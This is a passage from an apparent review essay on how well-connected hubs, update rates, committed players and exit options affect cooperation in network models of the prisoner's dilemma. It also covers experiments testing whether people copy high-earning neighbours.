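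η(2) / [η(3) − η(1)]

The walkers trace copying backwards in time. If they soon meet, the two players probably got their strategies from the same source recently, so they probably have the same strategy. The players are more likely to have different strategies when η is large.

When a player revises, its neighbours compete to be copied, and any two of them are two steps apart. A cooperator pays a cost that a defecting rival avoids, and η(2) reflects how often the rival defects. The cooperator receives benefits from its own neighbours, one step away, while the rival's neighbours are three steps away from the cooperator. So η(3) − η(1) reflects how much more cooperation there is around the cooperator than around its rival.

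In a network of 100 players with six neighbours each and equal update rates, the formula gives 98/(100/6 − 2), or about 6.7. As the network grows, the ratio approaches 6, the number of neighbours.

Applied to the double star with 50 leaves per hub, the formula shows how much the hubs' update rate matters:

| How often a hub revises | Critical ratio g/c |
|---|---|
| 1/51 as often as a leaf | 1.06 |
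| As often as a leaf | 2.5 |
| 51 times as often as a leaf | 28 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma only if g is larger than c, so hubs that update slowly remove almost the whole obstacle to cooperation on this network.

### From worst network to best

Meng and colleagues found the same pattern in a wider variety of simulations. They compared lattice, random, small-world and scale-free networks, each with about 100 players and an average degree of 6, and ran each setting ten million times. With equal update rates, the scale-free network had the highest critical ratio and the lattice the lowest. When each player's update rate was one over its degree, the order reversed, and the scale-free network became the best for cooperation. This advantage grew when hubs updated even more slowly. Making hubs update more often than other players increased the scale-free network's original disadvantage.

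They explain the reversal by counting cooperating neighbours. When all players update at the same rate, a cooperator has on average one more cooperating neighbour than a defector. If Q is the number of extra cooperating neighbours, the critical ratio is roughly the average degree divided by Q, so an average degree of 6 and a Q of 1.5 would give a ratio of 4. Slow hubs raise Q above 1 because they keep cooperating long enough for their neighbours to copy them, while fast hubs lower it below 1.

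In plots of single runs on scale-free networks, hubs that updated slowly cooperated for long periods and rarely switched to defection. They also had a larger share of cooperating neighbours during these periods than hubs that updated at the ordinary rate or faster.

As a general rule, the better connected of two linked players should revise less often. Meng and colleagues also wrote an algorithm that searches for the update rates with the lowest critical ratio. On scale-free networks, it gave well-connected players low rates and players with few links high ones, even though it wasn't programmed to slow the hubs.

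### Why a takeover isn't a jump

The critical ratio describes how likely one cooperator is to take over eventually, however long that takes. Slow hubs can make a takeover both more likely and slower. Once the first hub in the double star is cooperating, the other hub picks it in one revision out of 51. The wait averages 51 rounds if hubs revise once per round, but about 2,600 rounds if they revise 1/51 as often.

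Weak selection also rules out the cascades that a single high score can set off on Kim and colleagues' grid. In Meng's model, a player with four neighbours copies a hub about a quarter of the time, almost regardless of what the hub earns. Meng, Cornelius and colleagues (2023) explain in an earlier version of the same work, *Doubly heterogeneous networks facilitate the emergence of collective cooperation*, that they use weak selection because no theory yet exists for strong selection.

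The main model has no mutation after the first cooperator appears. In one extension, a new mutant can appear whenever the population reaches full cooperation or full defection, so the population can switch back and forth between the two. Players' long-run payoffs were highest when hubs revised slowly. But a high average payoff could come from many short periods of cooperation or a few long ones, so we can't tell from it how often the population switched.

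### Do unequal networks help or not?

When all players update at the same rate, scale-free networks are the worst for cooperation in Meng's study but the best in the study by Santos and colleagues. Meng measured one cooperator's chance of taking over, whereas Santos and colleagues started with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors and measured the average density of cooperators. However, the difference in copying rules matters more than the difference in measures.

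With summed payoffs and proportional imitation, a hub with a high payoff rarely switches strategy, even if it revises every round. The cooperating hub in the two-hub example had only a 0.4% chance of defecting in the first round. Under Meng's rule, the same hub would have about a 51% chance of defecting when it revised, because 26 of its 51 neighbours defect and its own payoff does not lower that chance.

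Meng and colleagues checked this with their own copying rule and equal update rates, and measured the average cooperator density as the earlier studies had. Cooperation was now lower on unequal networks than on networks where degrees were similar. Unequal networks therefore help cooperation when a high total payoff or a low update rate keeps the hubs from switching often.

### Hubs that make fewer random switches

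A low update rate limits how often a hub copies others, but most of the jumps on fixed networks start with a mutation. Pinheiro, Pacheco and Santos (2021), in *Stable leaders pave the way for cooperation under time-dependent exploration rates*, come closer to testing this by giving hubs and other players different rates of mutation, which they call "exploration". Their Barabási–Albert networks have 1,000 players and an average degree of 4. Players sum their payoffs and use the Fermi rule.

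Pinheiro and colleagues define leaders as players whose degree is at least two thirds of the highest in the network. By the usual formulas, the highest degree in such a network is about 63, so only two or three players have the 42 links needed to qualify. When selection was of intermediate strength and leaders mutated less than everyone else, cooperation was up to 50% higher than without mutation. When selection was much weaker or stronger, mutation always lowered cooperation.

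They also tried mutation rates that started high and fell over time, as when people experiment in a new situation and then settle down. If the rates fell equally fast for everyone, cooperation ended up lower than it would have been without mutation. If the leaders' rates fell sooner than everyone else's, full cooperation was possible at the right strength of selection.

Changing the behaviour of two or three players out of 1,000 can therefore have a large effect on average cooperation. Pinheiro and colleagues averaged the final number of cooperators over 100,000 runs, so their averages don't show whether steadier leaders prevented sudden collapses or just raised the usual level of cooperation.

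*Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system* (2026) reports a similar contrast in a model where players can also exchange costless messages. Moderate random exploration led to the most cooperation on lattices, small-world networks and random networks with equal degrees. On scale-free networks, any exploration lowered cooperation, probably because it disrupted the cooperating hubs.

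### Hubs that follow the majority

A hub could also become less disruptive by doing what most of its neighbours do. Szolnoki and Perc (2016), in *Leaders should not be conformists in evolutionary social dilemmas*, simulated populations in which some players were conformists. The others used the Fermi rule with averaged payoffs. A conformist with k neighbours, n of whom share its strategy, switches with probability

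1 / (1 + exp[(n − k/2)/K])

When the noise K is 0.1, conformists come close to following strict majority rule. A conformist with ten neighbours will almost certainly switch strategies if four of them share its current one and keep it if six do.

Szolnoki and Perc chose the conformists at random, with a preference for hubs, or with a preference for players with few links. On Barabási–Albert networks, cooperation was highest with the preference for players with few links and lowest with the preference for hubs. The choice made little difference when almost nobody or almost everybody conformed.

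The same ranking appeared on random networks, where degrees are less unequal, and in the full prisoner's dilemma. Szolnoki and Perc report that it also holds with summed payoffs. They then tested networks where every player had the same degree but a few were much better at passing on their strategies. Cooperation again did better when these influential players did not conform, so the effect depends on influence rather than on the number of links itself.

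Their explanation is that a hub can build a large group of followers with the same strategy only if it is free to differ from its neighbours at first. Groups of cooperators then spread because they earn more than groups of defectors. A conforming hub instead follows its neighbours, which have too few links to build a large group themselves.

Conformity should also stop a hub from starting some jumps. If 60 of a hub's 100 neighbours cooperate and the hub defects by mistake, it will almost certainly return to cooperation the next time it revises its strategy. A hub that ignores the majority can keep defecting and win over more of its neighbours. Ignoring the majority may therefore let hubs destroy cooperation as well as spread it. Szolnoki and Perc's model has no mutation, and they report only the average level of cooperation after the population has settled, so their results don't show whether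 conformity prevents these jumps.

### Players who always cooperate

Zealots, or committed players, never change strategy, whatever they earn. Masuda (2012), in *Evolution of cooperation driven by zealots*, added committed cooperators to an infinite, well-mixed population playing the weak prisoner's dilemma. The ratio of committed to ordinary players is y, so y = 0.1 means ten committed players for every 100 ordinary ones.

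A player's chance of being the one that others copy is proportional to 1 − w + w × (its average payoff), where w is the strength of selection. When nearly everyone cooperates, this works out to 1 for a cooperator and 1 − w + wb for a defector. The committed players add to the number of cooperators whom others can copy, but they can't turn into defectors themselves. Cooperation therefore spreads to all the ordinary players if

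1 + y ≥ 1 − w + wb, or b ≤ 1 + y/w

With y = 0.1 and weak selection (w = 0.1), everyone ends up cooperating at any temptation b up to 2. With strong selection (w = 1), this happens only up to b = 1.1, and at b = 1.5 Masuda's equations give 20% cooperation among the ordinary players.

Results were similar when the committed players cooperated unconditionally only 90% of the time and otherwise copied others like ordinary players. The outcome also didn't depend on how many ordinary players cooperated at the start, so the population has no tipping point. Masuda points out that everyone in this model has equal influence, so it can't show whether committed hubs would be more effective.

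### When a committed minority tips the population

In *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots*, Cardillo and Masuda (2019) looked for a critical mass, a share of committed cooperators at which the rest of the population suddenly starts cooperating. They used the Fermi rule.

In a well-mixed population, the effect of committed cooperators depended mainly on the game. In the stag hunt, cooperation among ordinary players jumped from almost zero to 100% when about 15% of the population was committed. There was no such jump in the prisoner's dilemma or snowdrift. In snowdrift, adding committed cooperators reduced cooperation among the others, because defecting against a reliable cooperator gives a high payoff.

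Weaker selection reduced the number of committed cooperators needed to tip the stag hunt into cooperation. In the calculation for an infinite population, cutting the strength of selection to a tenth lowered this threshold from about 40 per 100 ordinary players to about 8. Payoffs had less influence on whom ordinary players copied, so they copied the committed cooperators more often even while defection was earning more.

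Cardillo and Masuda then simulated networks of 1,000 players with an average degree of 6. They placed the committed cooperators at random and started everyone else as defectors. On Barabási–Albert networks with summed payoffs, the prisoner's dilemma now had a critical mass too, at about 25% of players. Networks whose players had similar degrees showed no comparable effect, and with averaged payoffs the shape of the network made little difference. Unequal degrees helped only when hubs could earn high payoffs from their many links, as in the two-hub model.

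The threshold of a quarter of the population is large, but it applies to randomly chosen players, most of whom have few links. Cardillo and Masuda expect that choosing well-connected players would lower it, although they didn't test this. The degree formula for Barabási–Albert networks gives a rough estimate. The best-connected fraction s of players holds about √s of all link ends, so the top 6% hold about a quarter of them. If the threshold depends on how many of an ordinary player's neighbours are committed, then in a population of 1,000, about 60 well-connected players could have the same effect as 250 random ones. Even fewer might be enough, because hubs also earn more.

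Other simulations suggest that a few central players can lead a whole population to cooperate. In *Awareness in collective decision-making* (2026), players decide whether to contribute to a shared pot and also influence one another's opinions. The population settled into separate clusters of cooperators and defectors when no players were committed, but everyone eventually cooperated when the 15 most central players were committed to cooperation. A comparison with 15 committed players placed at random would show how much their position mattered.

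*Evolutionary game selection creates cooperative environments* (2023) placed about 3 to 12 cooperators on the hubs of scale-free networks with 2,500 players. These players could change strategy later, and the games could change too. If the games changed rarely, cooperation became very high however unequal the degrees were. If the games could change at every opportunity, the hubs were less effective at promoting cooperation on networks with more equal degrees.

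Fixing a hub's strategy doesn't always keep a population steady. On Kim and colleagues' grid, cooperation kept breaking down even when the influential node always defected.

### Hubs that leave the game

Players might also stop playing. *Exit rights open complex pathways to cooperation* (2020) models this as a third strategy that earns a small payoff whatever the others do. *Granting leaders priority exit options promotes and jeopardizes cooperation in social dilemmas* (2024) examines which players on a scale-free network should have this option, comparing hubs, players with few links and a random selection.

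When the dilemma was weak, letting hubs leave greatly reduced cooperation, especially if only a few players had the right to leave. When the dilemma was strong, letting them leave increased cooperation, because players with few links could then form stable cooperating groups. This fits the idea that hubs amplify whatever strategy they have. They mostly support cooperation under a weak dilemma, so it suffers when they leave, but they are more likely to defect under a strong one, and the other players may then be better off without them.

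Who linked to whom also mattered. Random exit worked best when well-connected players tended to link to each other, but giving hubs priority increased cooperation substantially in networks where hubs mostly linked to players with few connections. Hubs in these networks are harder to replace, since each has many neighbours who depend on it.

### Changing games on a star

A hub has more power in a single star than in any other network, because the leaves can copy only the hub. *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations*, by Zhang and colleagues, uses the same copying rule as Meng and colleagues, with equal update rates and averaged payoffs. It shows that under these conditions the critical ratio on a star is infinite, so no benefit is large enough to make selection favour cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

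Payoffs matter only when the hub revises and has to choose between leaves. Every leaf receives the same benefit from the hub, which is zero if the hub defects. A cooperating leaf also pays the cost c, so it always earns less than a defecting leaf, however large the benefit is.

This changes if some games are randomly replaced with snowdrift, in which a player who cooperates with a defector also gets the benefit. Next to a defecting hub, a defecting leaf earns nothing in either game. If a share p of the games are snowdrift, a cooperating leaf earns pg − c on average, which is positive when g/c is above 1/p. If half the games are snowdrift, a leaf next to a defecting hub therefore earns more by cooperating when the benefit is more than twice the cost.

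When the hub cooperates, defecting leaves still have the advantage, so selection favours cooperation overall only at a somewhat higher ratio. For a very large star, this critical ratio is about 2.75 when half of the games are snowdrift and about 15 when a tenth are. Even rare snowdrift games make it finite. Zhang and colleagues say that snowdrift games weaken the hub's structural dominance, since a defecting hub can no longer make defection the best choice for every leaf.

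The critical ratio can also shift when the game changes in response to what players do. On two large stars joined at their hubs, the ratio for the prisoner's dilemma is 2.5. It falls to 1.92 if two players who both cooperate next play a game whose benefit is higher by c, while all other pairs play the less profitable game. The same rule makes cooperation harder in the snowdrift game, raising the ratio from 0.89 to 1.07.

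In the simulations, rewarding mutual cooperation in this way did not noticeably change how long a takeover took. As with slow hubs, making cooperation more likely to win doesn't necessarily make the shift in behaviour more sudden.

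## Experiments with people on networks

In most models where a hub sets off a sudden change in cooperation, its neighbours copy it because it earns more than they do. Researchers have tested whether people copy higher-earning neighbours by having volunteers play the same kinds of games for money with anonymous neighbours on a network.

### Hubs among 604 students

In December 2011, 1,229 students from 42 high schools in Aragón, Spain, played a weak prisoner's dilemma at the same time. Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012) report the results in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*. Mutual cooperation paid 7 units, a defector earned 10 from a cooperator, and every other outcome paid nothing, so the temptation b was about 1.43. Each round, each student chose one of two colours and played that choice against all their neighbours.

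The software placed 625 students on a 25 × 25 lattice, where each had four neighbours. The other 604 played on a network where the number of neighbours ranged from 2 to 16 and followed a power law with an exponent of 2.7. By that formula, these students had about 3.2 neighbours on average, and about 17 had ten or more.

Everyone kept the same neighbours for 51 rounds. Cooperation started near 60%, fell quickly to about 40% and then more slowly to about 30%. The curves for the two networks were almost identical. The students then played another 59 rounds in which their neighbours changed every round, and cooperation was low from the start.

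Hubs didn't behave noticeably differently from other players. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found no significant relationship between a player's degree and how much they cooperated, but so few students had many neighbours that the estimates for hubs are imprecise.

The experiment is a weak test of the models in which hubs cause jumps, partly because the students did not always see their neighbours' true earnings. To hide how many neighbours anyone had, the software rescaled each neighbour's earnings to the viewer's own number of neighbours. A cooperating hub with 16 neighbours, ten of whom cooperated, would earn 70 units, but a student with two neighbours would see 8.75. A defector with two neighbours, one of them a cooperator, would earn 10 and so look more successful to that student than the hub.

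The students were in effect comparing averaged payoffs. At a temptation this high, Wu and colleagues' simulations with averaged payoffs also produced very little cooperation on either kind of network. So finding the same level of cooperation on both networks doesn't by itself show that people ignore payoffs. The students also couldn't tell which neighbours were hubs, so they couldn't favour hubs as Ren's players do.

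Jumps would have been hard to see in any case. The best-connected student could directly affect 16 others, less than 3% of the network. On Kim and colleagues' grid, a fifth of the players watch the same node, and the longer waits between breakdowns average almost 2,000 rounds.

### Do people copy high earners?

The students' individual choices are better evidence. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found that the largest difference in earnings per link that a student could see did not help to predict the student's next move. The student's own last move did, and so did the share of neighbours who had cooperated. This pattern is called moody conditional cooperation. On the network with unequal degrees, their fitted lines give these chances of cooperating in the next round:

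| Student's last move | If no neighbour cooperated | If all neighbours cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 48% | 60% |
| Defected | 31% | 28% |

These responses are too weak for a cascade. If a hub switches to defection, the share of cooperators around a neighbour with four links falls by 25 percentage points. If that neighbour has just cooperated, their chance of cooperating again falls by only about 3 percentage points. The best-connected student had 16 neighbours. Even if all of them had just cooperated and had only two links each, that student's switch to defection would make one of them defect on average. Under the imitate-the-best rule, all 16 could defect at once.

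The lines are averages over people who behaved differently, including some who almost always cooperated and some who almost always defected. The computer also made about 10% of the moves, when students ran out of time, and it usually repeated the student's last move. The averaging and the computer's moves both make a person's last move seem to affect the next one more than it does.

Some months before these results were published, *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) simulated a mixture of cooperators, defectors and moody conditional cooperators and predicted that the network would make no difference. The model didn't predict the slow decline in cooperation, which Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues think came from conditional cooperators gradually giving up and defecting.

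Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2014), in *A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments*, looked for payoff copying in three experiments on lattices: the Aragón experiment, one in Madrid with 169 people who had eight neighbours each, and one in Germany with 240 people in groups of 16.

People made the same move as the highest earner in their neighbourhood 63% to 76% of the time. But with only two possible moves, they would often match the highest earner by chance. To estimate how often, Grujić and colleagues kept each person's sequence of moves but shuffled the people's positions on the lattice 1,000 times. The shuffled data gave similar results, so they found no significant evidence that people imitate the best, although they say their test can't definitely exclude it.

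The Fermi rule at first seemed to fit the German data. People were more likely to change moves the more their best-earning neighbour with the opposite move out-earned them. But this gap in earnings also depends on how many neighbours cooperate. When Grujić and colleagues compared only people with the same number of cooperating neighbours, the gap no longer mattered. In simulations, moody conditional cooperators produced the Fermi-like pattern, but players following the Fermi rule did not behave like moody conditional cooperators.

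People also switch moves spontaneously far more often than simulated players do. In the German experiment, people switched even when all their neighbours were making the same move, and the original researchers had to assume a spontaneous switching rate of about 30% to explain this. Kim and Holme typically set the mutation rate at 0.1%, and quasi-stable levels of cooperation would probably not persist if 30% of players switched at random.

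None of these three experiments had a comparison group that couldn't see neighbours' earnings. Grujić and Lenaerts (2020) included one in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, in which 144 people played 50 rounds in groups of 16, on lattices where each person had four neighbours. Everyone saw their neighbours' moves, but only 80 people also saw their neighbours' earnings.

Cooperation fell from about 50% to between 30% and 40% in both treatments, but people who could see earnings reacted more strongly when a neighbour did better. The fitted model gave a person about a 29% chance of changing moves in either treatment when there was no gap in earnings. When the person was 10 points behind, the estimated chance was 44% with earnings visible and 35% without. A round paid at most 24 points.

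People therefore seem to pay some attention to their neighbours' earnings, but much less than most of the models assume. Grujić and Lenaerts note that a large gap in earnings might provoke an emotional reaction instead of deliberate copying. Their statistics treat every decision as independent, but people in a group influence each other, so the nine groups are weaker evidence than the reported significance levels imply.

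### How far one person's behaviour spreads

A hub's switch could still spread if people respond to their neighbours' choices and their own neighbours respond in turn. Suri and Watts (2011) tested this in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*. They recruited people online to play in fixed networks of 24 players, each with five neighbours. In each of ten rounds, every player received 10 points and decided how many to contribute to a pot shared with their neighbours. Each point contributed helped the group but returned less than a point to the contributor.

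People filled all the positions in 23 sessions. The networks ranged from four separate groups of six to a random network, and network structure had no significant effect on contributions.

In other sessions, a computer played four of the 24 positions, and Suri and Watts didn't tell participants. In 30 sessions, the computer players contributed either everything or nothing in every round, and almost every person had exactly one of them as a neighbour. People gave more when that neighbour gave everything and less when it gave nothing.

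In another 20 sessions, Suri and Watts tested whether generosity would spread further. They had the four computer players contribute everything and placed them in two linked pairs, so that some people were next to them and others were two steps away. Direct neighbours of the computer players gave more than people with no such neighbour, but those next to two gave less than those next to one. Suri and Watts think that too much generosity tempts people to free ride. People two steps away gave slightly less than people in the same positions had given in sessions without computer players.

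A year earlier, Fowler and Christakis (2010) had reached a different conclusion in *Cooperative behavior cascades in human social networks*. They reanalysed an older experiment in which 240 people played six rounds in groups of four, and no two people were grouped together more than once. Each person received 20 units per round and could contribute any number of them. Every unit contributed paid 0.4 units to each member of the group.

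For each extra unit that someone contributed, each of the other group members gave 0.19 units more in the next round, when they were in new groups. People who then met those members gave 0.07 units more a round later. The effect spread one step further, at 0.06 units, only in a version of the game where people could pay to punish each other. Fowler and Christakis estimate that, over the whole game, one extra unit in the first round led other people to give about three more.

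The evidence for direct influence is strong because the experimenters assigned the groups at random, so people can't have behaved like their former partners simply by choosing similar ones. The effect at three steps is more doubtful. Fowler and Christakis describe the indirect effects as chains of direct ones. In the version with punishment, the direct effect was 0.18, so the effect at three steps should be about 0.18³, or 0.006. The reported effect is ten times as large, and even the lower end of its 95% confidence interval is 0.02, so something other than a simple chain probably contributed to it.

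Suri and Watts object that a "step" means something different when groups change every round than it does in a fixed network. A person influenced in one group takes that behaviour to the next, so the measured distance partly reflects how long people keep a habit. Fowler and Christakis show that people can carry influence to new partners, while Suri and Watts found no sign that generosity spread beyond direct neighbours in a fixed network. But Suri and Watts could have missed a weak effect, since in Fowler and Christakis's data the effect at the second step was only about a third as strong as at the first.

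Neither experiment recreated the conditions for a hub-triggered cascade. Everyone had the same number of partners, so there were no hubs, and Suri and Watts's computer players never changed their behaviour during a session. Suri and Watts's participants also saw their neighbours' contributions but not their earnings, so they couldn't copy a high earner. The effects were small as well. In Fowler and Christakis's analysis, one extra unit contributed by one player led the three other group members to give a total of 0.57 units more in the next round, whereas a single high score on Kim and colleagues' grid can make about 155 players defect at once.

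In *Low-cost, high-impact altruistic punishment promotes cooperation cascades in human social networks*, Bond (2019) found that cooperation spread from person to person in every version of the game he analysed. It spread further and lasted longer when punishment cost the punisher little and had a large effect.

### Influence without payoff copying

Modellers could reply that people might copy a hub because that person is visible or respected, not only because of high earnings. A sudden drop in cooperation only requires many players to copy the same person at about the same time. Kim and colleagues' own example, smoking among adolescents, has more to do with status than payoffs.

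Experiments with central players give this reply some support. Eckel, Fatas and Wilson (2010), in *Cooperation and Status in Organizations*, put people in groups of four in which one central player observed the others and was observed by them. They gave the central position to either the highest or the lowest scorer on a trivia quiz. The effect of having a central player depended on that player's status, although the quiz had nothing to do with the game.

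Competition for status can also motivate the central player. Offerman, Schram and Van Leeuwen found in *Competition for status creates superstars* that it encouraged one core player to provide benefits for the whole group.

However, central players don't always lead. *Expectations, network centrality, and public good contributions* reports an experiment with star networks in India. The central players gave no more than the average of the others, although the group would have gained if they had given more. When the experimenters told them what the others expected, they often adjusted their contributions to match. They were partly following their neighbours, like the conforming hubs in Szolnoki and Perc's simulations.

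Another model without payoff copying fits the Aragón data. In this model, from *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016), people weigh their own interests against conforming to a norm. The model suggests that this balance can bring human groups close to a critical point, where a small disturbance can have a large effect. Sudden changes might therefore be possible even if people don't copy high earners. But the model's fit to the average level of cooperation doesn't show that a hub could cause a sudden change.

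Replacing payoffs with status would also change the jumps. In the models, a defecting hub loses its influence once its neighbours have copied it. If people followed the hub for its status, they would keep defecting as long as it did. A respected hub could also start a surge by cooperating among defectors, which almost never works in Ren's prisoner's dilemma. We would therefore expect more steps and fewer spikes, with each step following a decision by the hub.

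Moody conditional cooperation seems to count against this reply, because people responded to the share of neighbours who cooperated, and a hub is only one neighbour among several. But the students in Aragón didn't know which neighbours were hubs, so that experiment couldn't show whether a hub's status would have affected their choices.

### Making a hub switch

None of these experiments made a well-connected participant switch strategy mid-game to see whether cooperation would jump, and no later experiment appears to have done so. The closest recent work placed people with strong fairness preferences in well-connected positions, but the participants played an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer.

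A direct test could adapt Holme's method of flipping one player at a time. For example, 200 people could play on a fixed network in which one hub has 50 neighbours and everyone else has about four. A computer would play the hub, and the experimenters would tell participants that computers might play some positions. The hub would cooperate until the share of cooperators settled, then start defecting in a randomly chosen round. In comparison sessions, either a computer player with four neighbours would make the same switch or no computer player would.

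The experimenters could also show some groups only their neighbours' moves, and show other groups each person's total earnings, average earnings or number of neighbours as well. If cooperation fell sharply only when total earnings were visible, this would support payoff copying. If it fell when people could see which player was the hub but not what that player earned, the hub's visibility or status would be a better explanation.

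This design could detect a cascade, but a weak response would be hard to detect. If 35% of 200 people cooperate and they decide independently, the cooperator density typically differs from its average by about 3.4 percentage points by chance. If all the hub's cooperating neighbours copied its defection, the density would fall by about 9 points in one round. If they responded like the students in Aragón, it would fall by less than 1 point. The experimenters would need many sessions to measure such a small effect, because people in the same network influence each other.

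A drop would also be easier to see if cooperation started high, but this is difficult to arrange. In *Static Network Structure Can Stabilize Human Cooperation*, Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014) report high and stable cooperation when the benefit-to-cost ratio is greater than the number of neighbours. Grujić and Lenaerts chose payoffs that met this condition, with a ratio of 5 and four neighbours, but cooperation still fell below 40%.

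In experiments with over 2,000 students in China, letting people choose a separate move for each neighbour raised cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma from 14% to over 80% (Kobe University, 2025). But it could also prevent the cascade that the experiment is meant to detect. In the models, a player who copies a defecting hub defects against all its own neighbours, whereas a person who can choose separately could defect against the hub and keep cooperating with everyone else.
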